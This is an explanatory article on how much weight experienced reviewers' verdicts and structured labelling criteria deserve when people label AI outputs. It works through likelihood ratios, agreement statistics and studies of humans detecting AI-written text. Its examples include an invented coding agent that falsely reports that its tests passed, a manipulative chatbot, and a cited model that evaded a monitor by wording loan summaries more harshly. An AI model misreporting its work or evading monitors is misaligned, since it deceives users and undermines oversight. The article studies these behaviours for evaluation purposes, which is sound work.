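# Experienced reviewers' unstructured judgement and structured labelling criteria: how much weight each deserves as evidence

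## What does it mean to give a reviewer's verdict weight as evidence?

People who check the output of AI systems label it as, for example, deceptive, unsafe, poor or acceptable. Developers train models on those labels, and researchers use them to test whether automated detectors work. Some labels come from experienced people who read an item and say what they think of it. Others come from trained raters who follow written instructions. Medicine, forensic science and school examining also have both kinds of judge, and in each field anyone who hears a verdict has to decide how far to change their mind because of it.

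In an invented case, an AI coding agent tells its user that all the tests passed, but the log above that message shows that it never ran them. A reviewer who has read such transcripts for ten years reads this one and calls it deceptive. A second reviewer, one month into the job, works from a protocol with three conditions: the agent said something false, had information to the contrary, and said it to bring about some outcome. She ticks the first two, finds nothing in the transcript that bears on the third, and records "not deceptive".

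The reviewer made an *unstructured judgement*, a classification from overall impression with no written criteria or fixed procedure. The rater used *structured criteria*, written conditions an item must meet to receive a label or score. Her criteria are part of a *labelling protocol*, which also includes the training, worked examples, blinding (withholding information that could sway raters), double labelling, and the method for settling disagreements. Two teams can use identical criteria but very different protocols, so knowing that raters were given criteria leaves much of the labelling process unknown.

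### What a protocol can fix

"Structured" covers what the rater looks at, how she scores each feature, and how the scores combine into a verdict. A team can fix one of these and leave the others to discretion.

Medicine has examples with all three fixed. A clinical prediction rule estimates the probability of a condition from a few findings. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) reproduces one for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The clinician scores only four features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The weights are 1.27 for female sex, 0.78 for opioids after surgery, 0.72 for not smoking and 0.65 for a history of postoperative nausea or motion sickness. A formula turns the weighted sum, plus a constant, into a probability, so clinicians who give the same four scores get the same result.

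The protocol in the invented case is looser. It specifies what the rater looks at and how to combine her answers (all three conditions must hold), but not how to score each condition. It doesn't define what counts as saying something *in order to* bring about an outcome, or cover what to do when the transcript doesn't show the motive. She treated that as a "no". Another rater with the same sheet might have inferred the motive from the situation and ticked the box, and the answer to that condition would then be an unstructured judgement. Cowley and colleagues advise developers to check how well different people agree on each predictor for roughly this reason. They also warn against totalling risk factors under arbitrary weights, because such rules are much less accurate than ones that estimate the weights jointly from data. The same criticism applies to a *rubric*, a list of criteria whose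 points or yes/no answers add up to a score, if its author chose the points by feel.

### How far a flag should move belief

To decide which of the two people to believe, a reader needs their error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a reviewer flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that the reviewer flags (medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus this figure). The *base rate* is the share of true cases among all the items under review.

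The first two combine into the *likelihood ratio*. *Likelihood ratios*, an introduction for clinicians, defines it as the probability of a test result in a patient with the disorder divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. For a reviewer who either flags an item or passes it, that gives two numbers:

- likelihood ratio of a flag = sensitivity ÷ false positive rate
- likelihood ratio of a non-flag = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

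A ratio of 1 means the verdict provides no evidence. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the verdict should change our beliefs.

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of deceptive transcripts (the sensitivity) and 10% of honest ones (the false positive rate), and 5% of transcripts are deceptive. Out of 1,000 transcripts, the reviewer flags 40 of the 50 deceptive ones and 95 of the 950 honest ones. So 40 of the 135 flags are correct, and the probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive is about 30%. Odds give the same result more quickly. The odds of deception before the verdict are 1 to 19, and a flag multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8, to give 8 to 19, or about 30%. Both calculations apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

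About 70% of the reviewer's flags are wrong, which is more than many people expect from a reviewer who catches four in five deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags only one honest transcript in ten. This happens because honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones by nineteen to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than correct flags. When the same reviewer doesn't flag a transcript, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22, which lowers the probability of deception from 5% to about 1.2%.

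If the same reviewer flags a transcript in a batch where half are deceptive, perhaps because a test team set out to provoke deception, the probability that the transcript is deceptive is 89%. In a batch with one deceptive transcript in 200, it is about 4%. The likelihood ratio is 8 in both batches, which makes it the natural measure of how much evidence the reviewer's verdict provides, separate from the base rate. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, calls likelihood ratios "largely independent of disease prevalence". The ratio can still change, though. If the deceptive transcripts in real use are subtler than the ones used to measure the reviewer's accuracy, sensitivity drops and the ratio drops with it.

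The base rate is often the least certain of the three inputs. An ophthalmologist in south India can start from a prevalence figure, as *Likelihood ratios* reports that the most common form of glaucoma affects about 2.5% of people over 40 there. Even in medicine, though, the starting figure for an individual patient is contentious, and *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses the resulting controversy over using Bayes' theorem in diagnosis at all. Someone reviewing AI transcripts rarely has a figure as reliable as the one for glaucoma. An uncertain base rate is a reason to report the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can use their own base rate.

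The two ratios also show why asking whose judgement carries more weight may have no single answer, even for one pair of people. Suppose (these figures are invented too) that the ten-year reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the protocol rater 50% and 2%. A flag from the reviewer has a likelihood ratio of 3. A flag from the rater would have one of 25. But she did not flag the transcript, and her non-flag has a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.98, about 0.51, so it only halves the odds. Strict criteria can make for strong accusations and weak acquittals. (Multiplying 3 by 0.51 to get a joint verdict is legitimate only if the two people's mistakes are independent.)

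### Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy

Calculating sensitivity and false positive rates requires an *answer key*, a set of labels that count as correct, and there may be none for the items people most want to judge. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria*, a paper on blood tests, notes that a doctor who already knew which patients had the disease would not need the test. Without an answer key, a research team can still measure whether its raters agree with each other.

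*Reliability* is how far repeated judgements of the same item agree, whether or not they are right. *Validity* is how far a judgement tracks the property it is meant to measure. Judgements can easily be reliable without being valid. If raters are told to flag every transcript that contains a false statement, and are given a reference book, they will agree almost perfectly, but they will also flag every honest mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome", and explicitly exclude models that are merely wrong or that hallucinate. By that definition, the raters' labels would be reliable but would not be a valid measure of strategic deception.

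The malaria paper similarly distinguishes a test's ability to detect parasites in the blood from its ability to identify malaria as the cause of a patient's fever. Where many people carry the parasite, a positive result can correctly show that a patient has it but still be a poor guide to why they are ill.

Reliability limits validity, because scores that are mostly noise cannot track anything closely. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any other quantity cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.5 caps the correlation at about 0.71. Low agreement between raters is therefore a problem for a labelling effort, though fixing it would not by itself make the labels valid.

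Some properties are harder to agree on than others. *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012) contrasts a study of whether sepsis patients survived, where data collectors will hardly ever differ, with one that asks how red the skin around a wound is. Judging whether something is "deceptive" is much more like judging redness than recording survival, so agreement is harder to reach.

Raw percentage agreement flatters raters, because two people who guess will still coincide some of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 transcripts:

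| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rater A does not flag | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 transcripts out of 100. But each flags 15%, so if they flagged at random at that rate they would both flag 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of transcripts and both pass 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, which is 74.5% agreement for nothing. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

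kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.61 counts as "substantial" under the commonly used verbal bands, though these bands are based on their inventors' opinion, not on data.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If the two raters had both flagged 45 transcripts and both passed 45, and each had again flagged 5 that the other passed, raw agreement would still be 90% and kappa would be 0.80. If they had both passed 90 and each flagged 5 that the other passed, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would fall slightly below zero. Kappas from an experienced team and a protocol team that rated different sets of transcripts may therefore differ even if the teams are equally consistent.

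### Scores on a scale

For numerical scores, such as a quality rating from 1 to 10, researchers mostly report the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates the underlying ratio with six measurements of how far a spinal joint bends. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 ÷ (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43.

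The trouble is that there are several ICCs. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, gave guidelines for choosing among six forms, and Koo and Li count ten. The choice that does the most damage when readers overlook it is between the reliability of one rater and the reliability of the average of several. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, write the two forms so that the difference is plain:

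- single rater: item variance ÷ (item variance + rater error variance)
- average of k raters: item variance ÷ (item variance + rater error variance ÷ k)

When item variance equals error variance, one rater has an ICC of 0.50 and the average of four has 0.80. On Koo and Li's suggested scale, averaging raises reliability from "moderate" to "good", although no individual rater has improved. Averaging also raises the ICC in real data sets. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports 0.751 for a single listener and 0.99 for the average. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of information with a single-rater ICC of 0.31 and an averaged ICC of 0.99. These two forms of ICC also differ in some other assumptions, but averaging accounts for nearly all of the gap.

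A paper that reports 0.50 for lone experts and 0.80 for a panel of four raters with a rubric has not shown that the rubric helped. Koo and Li recommend choosing the form of the coefficient by how people will use the scores. If one person's rating will decide the matter, the single-rater figure is the relevant one, however many raters took part in the study. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that researchers who want to defend a rating protocol could search for whichever coefficient looks best.

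Averaging reduces only the errors on which raters differ, a limit the formula doesn't show. If all the raters mistake fluent prose for accurate prose, the ICC treats that shared error as a real difference between the items, and adding raters won't remove it.

### Facts and standards

All of these calculations assume that a reviewer's verdict can be wrong. This is plainly true for some labels. If a person wrote an essay, a reviewer who labels it machine-written is wrong, no matter how many colleagues agree. Other labels partly express a standard. Whether a reply to a grieving user is appropriate depends both on what the reply contains and on what the judge, or the judge's employer, thinks people should say to the bereaved.

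Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two things a team might want from labels of this second sort. The team can survey its raters' own beliefs, in which case disagreement is part of the finding and "error rate" has almost no meaning. Or it can write one belief into the guidelines and ask everyone to apply it. Raters can then make errors, but only relative to the guidelines, which may be bad.

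*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a team can reduce a standard to factual questions by listing the features that breach it. The study used four made-up rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs, and a comment policy for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. One group of online workers never saw the rule and only said whether each feature was present in an item. The researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any of the three. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. There were 2,000 items for each rule, and 20 people in each group judged each item.

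Logically the two routes should give the same answer, but the feature route produced more violations, by less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who had the rule in front of them were less likely to say that the feature was present. Telling the feature group what the judgement was about (clothes for an office or school, say) did not close the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation can do more harm than a wrong description. All the participants came from one crowdwork platform, so experienced reviewers may not behave the same way.

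The error rate in that experiment depends on which labels are used as the answer key, even though the data are the same. The checklist raises false alarms if the direct verdicts are the key, but if the checklist is the key, the people who judged directly missed violations. Balagopalan and colleagues argue for using the direct verdicts, on the ground that an automated system is supposed to reproduce the judgement people actually make, but they leave open which procedure is the correct way to judge. For a label of this kind, an error rate is a rate of disagreement with a chosen key, so it should be reported with the name of that key.

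Calling a model "deceptive" makes a claim about its beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues argue that such claims are hard to establish at best and possibly underdetermined for current language models. In one of their examples, a model learned to summarise loan applications from disfavoured nationalities in harsher words, which got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model may have planned the concealment, or it may have acted by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. To tell the two apart, Smith and colleagues recommend putting the model into closely related situations, changing what it has reason to believe, and watching whether its behaviour changes too.

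The invented coding agent poses the same problem. Somebody could rerun it with a note that the user will repeat the tests, and see whether it still claims they passed. The result would be direct evidence about the condition the rater left blank, and neither she nor the reviewer with ten years' experience could have got it from the original transcript.

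## When does experience make a judgement accurate without written criteria?

The reviewer in the invented case has read agent transcripts for ten years. Some people gain little more than confidence from long practice, so her experience should count in her favour only if she learned in that time to tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones.

Gary Klein, who studied professionals with good intuitions, and Daniel Kahneman, who ran experiments in which intuition failed, wrote a paper together to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they conclude that skilled intuition needs an environment with valid cues, which are observable features with a stable relation to what the person is judging. It also needs long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback, so that the person can learn the cues. Years of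 experience don't guarantee either condition.

### Cues and feedback

Some environments offer nothing to learn. A building that is about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs of it, so a commander can come to know them. No public information is likely to predict a stock's future price, because traders would already have acted on it, and a trader's hunch therefore deserves less trust than a fire commander's, however long both have worked. Valid cues don't have to give certainty. Poker players lose hands they played well, but the better player still wins more over time. (Kahneman and Klein call such environments "high-validity", which is a fact about the world and not about anyone's judgement.)

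When both conditions hold, intuition works by recognition. Klein and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies and found that they usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander matched the fire to patterns he had built up over more than a decade, which brought a plausible action to mind. He imagined carrying it out, did it if it seemed to work, and changed it if it had a flaw. He went on to the next most plausible action only if he couldn't fix the first. Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*.

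The commander can catch a misreading when he imagines his plan going wrong. A reviewer who labels a transcript at sight also relies on recognition, but she has no action to rehearse, so she lacks this check unless she adds one, for instance by asking what an honest agent would have written in the same place.

Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. These nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how. The researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later work with nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which were turned into a training programme.

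So a person can have real knowledge that she can't put into words. It is harder to tell from this story how far a nurse's alarm should move a doctor's belief, because Kahneman and Klein don't report how many infants worried the nurses but turned out to be well. Without that number, we can't calculate the false positive rate, which we need for a likelihood ratio.

Feedback can also teach people the wrong intuitions. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgement, calls an environment *wicked* when it tends to do this. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he made his predictions come true by spreading the disease.

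### Ten years of what?

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter, Larrick and Feiler (2015) compare weather forecasters with clinical psychologists. Forecasters do very well. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make a forecast every day and know within 24 hours whether they were right. Clinical psychologists do badly by comparison. Early studies found practising clinicians no better at psychological diagnosis than psychology students, and later reviews reached similar conclusions. Larrick and Feiler point out that a clinician may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition she diagnosed.

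A profession is often too broad a category for deciding whether experience makes judgement accurate. The psychologist James Shanteau listed the occupations in which researchers had found real expertise and those in which experienced people performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession *fractionated expertise*, and they think it is the rule. For example, auditors may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein got that example from Shanteau in a personal communication, so it is weak evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who reliably spots broken code in a transcript may have no particular skill at spotting deceit in it.

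### The cost of inconsistency

Even a judge who has learned the right cues loses accuracy if she uses them inconsistently. Lewis Goldberg measured this loss in a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe. He asked 29 clinicians to say, from personality test profiles alone, whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had an independently assigned diagnosis to check against. Goldberg used regression to estimate how much weight each clinician put on each of the test's 11 scales. He then had each clinician classify new cases and used the regression model of that clinician to classify them too.

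The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, even though they were fitted to the clinicians' verdicts and not to correct diagnoses. (The formulas that Paul Meehl had compared with clinicians in 1954 were fitted to real outcomes.) A model had no information that its clinician lacked. Its advantage was that it always gave the same answer for the same profile.

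The arithmetic is short. Treat a judgement as a consistent policy plus random error unrelated to the truth:

correlation of judgement with truth = correlation of policy with truth × √(share of the judgement's variance that comes from the policy)

Suppose a clinician's policy correlates 0.50 with the truth and accounts for 70% of the variation in her judgements. Her actual judgements then correlate 0.50 × √0.70, or 0.42, with the truth, while a model of that policy still correlates 0.50.

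The model discards some valid insight along with the clinician's errors. If a clinician noticed that two scales matter only in combination, a weighted sum couldn't represent that. Goldberg's models were still more accurate than the clinicians, so any such insight improved the clinicians' accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it. The models might have missed more if the clinicians had also had an interview or a case history. Nevertheless, Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis found strong support, across many judgement studies, for the finding that models of judges outperform the judges themselves.

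### Five people who could recognise AI prose

Whether a person or a language model wrote an article is a matter of fact, so researchers can count a reader's mistakes. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, did this with 300 English non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each of those articles from the same title and subtitle. The readers were freelancers who labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, marked the passages that had influenced them and explained their decision in a paragraph. They had no training and no criteria for what counts as AI prose, and nobody told them which answers were wrong.

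On the first batch, five annotators who frequently used language models for writing work caught an average of 92.7% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 4.0% of the human-written ones. Four others, who didn't use the models for writing, averaged 56.7% and 51.7%. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 23 from the frequent users and 1.1 from the others. If one article in twenty were AI-written, a flag from a typical frequent user would raise the probability that an article was AI-written from 5% to about 55%. The others' verdicts were close to worthless, since a flag from one of them would raise it only to about 5.5%.

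Russell and colleagues elsewhere give the frequent users' false positive rate as 3.3%, and the individual results agree with that lower figure. The two rates differ by only one verdict out of 150, but this changes the likelihood ratio from 23 to 28, so ratios from small tests call for caution.

How the researchers selected these five people matters more. They began with five annotators of mixed backgrounds. Four did little better than chance, and one, who edited AI-generated text every day, was nearly perfect. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and gave them five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch. Four of those five scored at least 90% over the 60 articles and joined the original high scorer.

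A score of 54 out of 60 is too high to be explained by guessing, so the skill was real. But the 92.7% comes from the same batch that the researchers used to select the five, which inflates it. Six of the ten recruits with the right background did not qualify, so the paper's title claims too much. Frequent use of ChatGPT for writing seems useful for finding candidates, but not enough to show that someone is a skilled reader.

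The later batches are a fairer test because the researchers had already chosen their experts. The table gives sensitivity in per cent, with the false positive rate in brackets. The averages are calculated from the individual results.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, disguised | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five | 92.7 (3.3) | 94.0 (10.0) | 94.7 (4.0) | 79.3 (3.3) | 74.0 (7.3) |
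| Annotator 2 | 96.7 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 90.0 (10.0) | 86.7 (10.0) |
| Annotator 3 | 86.7 (6.7) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 16.7 (0) | 0 (3.3) |
| Majority of the five | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (0) | 100 (0) |

Over the last four batches, the five readers averaged about 85.5% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 6.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 14. A ratio of 14 is well below 23 but is still strong evidence from a single reader.

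In the study, Annotator 3 caught 93.3% of the AI articles in the third batch. After OpenAI released o1-pro, a newer model, the figure fell to 16.7% and finally to zero. According to Russell and colleagues, Annotator 3 took informal wording as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro wrote more informally, so the cue stopped being valid. Before the change, a judgement from Annotator 3 that an article was human-written cut the odds that a model had written it to about a fifteenth. Afterwards, the same judgement barely changed the odds. The false positive rate was 6.7% on the first batch and never above 3.3% after that, so an editor who heard only about wrongly accused authors would not have noticed the decline.

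Annotator 2 had a milder version of the same problem. This annotator relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and had no experience with Claude, Anthropic's model. On the Claude batch, the annotator's false positive rate rose from 0% to 30%, and a flag had a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because three other experts who had never used Claude caught at least 96.7% of its articles.

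The majority vote was barely affected. It misclassified one article in 300, which was generated by o1-pro, and never labelled a human-written article as AI-generated. The experts paid attention to different things. One noticed the names that models tend to invent, another considered whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third followed the flow of the argument. The other four could therefore outvote Annotator 3, whose judgement had stopped being useful. If two more experts had relied on informality as Annotator 3 did, the majority would have failed too.

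### What taught them

The experts got no feedback during the study, so they had learned to recognise AI text earlier. They probably learned by editing text they knew was AI-generated, since an editor who prompts ChatGPT and then corrects the result sees a labelled example every time. Russell and colleagues didn't test this, but *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of feedback in a randomised experiment.

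In one experiment, 254 Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs of passages, about 100 words long, and chose which passage in each pair was written by a person rather than GPT-4o. About half learned the right answer after every pair, and the rest learned their results only at the end. The feedback group got 65.1% right and improved during the task. The others got 55.4%, barely better than guessing, and didn't improve. In a forced choice between two texts, the likelihood ratio is the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so it was about 1.9 with feedback and 1.2 without. Even the ratio with feedback is far below that of Russell's experts, though 17 pairs of short passages is very little practice.

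Feedback seems to have worked partly by correcting mistaken strategies. Several people in the group without it were consistently wrong, so they must have been following some strategy. That group also tended to take the more readable passage for the human one. Their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times higher when the passage they found easier to read was the human one than when it was the AI one. In the group with feedback, the factor was about 3.4. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of error *attribute substitution*, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. The experiment may have encouraged it, since participants had to say which text was easier to read just before they said who wrote it.

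How often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy in either group. This need not contradict Russell and colleagues, since one of their four weak annotators also used language models daily, for a job in finance and operations. Frequent use gives people little reason to look closely at a model's sentences unless they are working on its prose.

Expertise in the subject of a text doesn't transfer well to detecting AI writing either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones, which gives their flags a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had difficulty telling AI-written abstracts in their own field from human ones, and seven university instructors came close to chance on student questions, though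 both groups are very small. All these people had spent years judging the quality of academic work, but presumably very few had ever found out which of it AI had written.

### Confidence

Kahneman and Klein argue against treating a confident intuitive judgement as stronger evidence than a hesitant one. People have no internal sign that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a lucky or mistaken one, and they tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Several weak pieces of evidence that agree can therefore make someone very confident.

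As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he got to know each one and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling persisted. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

In the AI-text studies, reviewers' confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy. Russell's weak annotators rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, close to the experts' 4.39, but their flags had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, compared with 23 for the experts' flags. In the experiment by Milička and colleagues, participants without feedback did worst when they were most certain, with accuracy falling below 50% at the top of the confidence scale. Participants with feedback were no more confident overall, but their high-confidence answers were more accurate.

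Weather forecasters' stated probabilities are excellent evidence because years of next-day results have corrected them. The weight a reviewer's stated certainty deserves depends on whether feedback has ever corrected it. Comparing her past confidence ratings with known answers would show how reliable her certainty is.

### Newer models

The articles in Russell's study came from models released in 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with human experts and 2026 models. The newer studies address the question indirectly.

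Practice can help reviewers recognise AI-written text only if the text still contains valid cues. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, provide good evidence that it does. They gave current language models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no tools or reference material, so they could succeed only if the text contained such cues. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Accuracy on stories from after the models' training cutoffs was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memorised test data can't explain much of the result.

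It is unclear whether people can learn those cues. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants rated news texts and could not distinguish human writing from the output of GPT-4o or of smaller open models. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements, and tiredness set in at around 30. But participants averaged just over two judgements each (2,318 in total), so this pattern must describe the few who kept going, who may have been keener than the rest.

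The most favourable recent result for human readers comes from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use language models to answer paid surveys. Two raters judged by eye which answers looked machine-written. They agreed well with each other (a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.72), and their joint verdicts mostly matched the study's detection rules. They passed 11 participants whom the rules flagged and flagged 6 whom the rules passed, but the rules are fallible, so the raters weren't necessarily wrong in these cases. The researchers attribute the raters' success to respondents not trying to hide anything, and expect it to be temporary.

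### The argument from tacit knowledge

Defenders of unstructured judgement often say that experts know more than they can tell, and that written criteria would discard what they can't tell. The neonatal nurses are an example of the first claim. Larrick and Feiler also support it, explaining that long practice makes deliberate steps automatic, after which experts struggle to describe how they decide and sometimes describe it wrongly.

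There is also some evidence that spelling out the cues can make judgements less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, who showed doctors skin conditions as photographs, as written lists of the visible features, or as a list followed by the photograph. Residents, the least experienced group, diagnosed more accurately when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when they saw the photograph afterwards. The lists were accurate but included irrelevant features that the specialists would normally have ignored. Criteria that named only the relevant features might not have had this effect.

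The ten-year reviewer's judgement should get neither more nor less weight because she can't list her reasons. Kahneman and Klein note that people whose intuitions aren't skilled are even less likely to know where their judgements come from, so we should expect both good and bad reviewers to have trouble explaining theirs. A fluent explanation is also little evidence of accuracy. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps eloquently, about the stars and is never right.

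Knowledge can be checked even if nobody can state it, contrary to what the argument suggests. Counting a judge's errors requires items with known answers, but the judge doesn't need criteria. A hospital could ask a nurse to write down every suspicion of infection before the blood test, then compare those notes with the test results after a year. Russell and colleagues measured their experts this way, with no theory of how the experts made their judgements.

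They also paid the five experts to list their clues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and gave it to GPT-4o as instructions for labelling the same 300 articles. When the model had to explain each verdict, the guidebook raised its sensitivity from 42% to 78% and its false positive rate from 2% to 10.7%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from 21 to about 7. Working alone on the same articles, the experts had averaged about 87% sensitivity and a 5.6% false positive rate. The guidebook apparently failed to capture some of their skill, or GPT-4o applied it poorly. The second explanation seems plausible because Desai and colleagues found GPT-4o only 55% accurate on prose without a guidebook, against 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

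### What a reviewer of AI outputs finds out

The case for trusting a reviewer with ten years' experience depends on the feedback she got after each verdict. An editor of AI text knows where the text came from, and a forecaster sees the next day's weather, so both can check their judgements. A reviewer who writes "deceptive" and closes the file doesn't find out whether the label was right.

Some other kinds of feedback would teach her the wrong lesson. If she hears only whether colleagues agreed, she will learn to predict their judgements. If her team investigates the transcripts she flags and archives the rest, she will hear about her false alarms but never her misses. Larrick and Feiler describe managers in the same position, who see how the people they hired turn out but not how the rejected candidates would have done. Her labels might also be used to train an automated detector. If its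 labels later match hers, she may take this as confirmation, much as the typhoid doctor did, though the detector has only learned to copy her.

She is probably also better at some judgements than at others. The log records whether the agent ran the tests, so she can check her judgement of that as often as she likes, and after ten years she is likely to be very good at it. But she may never be able to tell from a transcript whether the agent made its false claim *in order to* mislead the user. Skill at the first judgement gives her no practice at the second, yet she expresses both in one word and feels equally certain of both.

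A reviewer's experience can also go out of date. Annotator 3 went from excellent to useless during one study because of a single new model. A reviewer who learned to spot deception in last year's agents may be relying on cues that no longer work on this year's, and without feedback she has no way to notice. Her team could provide feedback by rerunning an agent under changed conditions, as with the note about repeating the tests, and showing her the result once she has committed to a verdict.

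## What do written criteria change in the labels that human raters give?

Reviewers with tested skill are hard to find when nobody can check their verdicts. A team that needs thousands of labels can instead write down its criteria and train other people to apply them. How much this helps depends on the criteria and on how the team uses the raters' answers.

### From a vague criterion to a usable one

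Suppose a company wants raters to find replies in which its customer-service chatbot manipulates people. At first it gives them only one instruction, "Flag the reply if it is manipulative." One rater flags any appeal to emotion, and another flags only lies. Both readings are consistent with the instruction, which doesn't define "manipulative."

A usable version might look like this:

> Write down what in particular, if anything, the reply urges the user to do or believe. Flag the reply if, while urging this, it does at least one of these things: (1) mentions a deadline, shortage or danger that the product facts contradict; (2) says that a refusal would hurt the chatbot; (3) leaves out a cost that the user asked about. Do not flag a reply only because it is warm, one-sided or persuasive. For example, if a user wants to cancel and the reply warns that her files will vanish tonight, flag it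 if the product facts say that the company keeps files for 90 days, but pass it if they say that the company deletes files on cancellation. If the product facts do not cover the point, answer "unclear" and note what is missing.

This version of the definition uses only things a rater can find in the text, so she doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot meant to manipulate anyone. The rater of the invented coding agent got stuck on a condition about motive because she couldn't see motive in the transcript. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, followed a similar rule when they tested an AI system that holds video consultations, with doctors in training playing the patients. A rater had to be able to verify each item on their case-specific scoring sheets from the recording alone, and each item had to matter enough that leaving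 it out could plausibly change the assessment or treatment.

Visible criteria can lead raters to pass bad replies that the criteria don't cover. If the chatbot flatters a lonely user into staying online until three in the morning, the reply meets the first condition but not the second, so a careful rater passes it. A reviewer who judged from overall impression might well have flagged it. The company can add flattery to the list only after somebody notices the gap.

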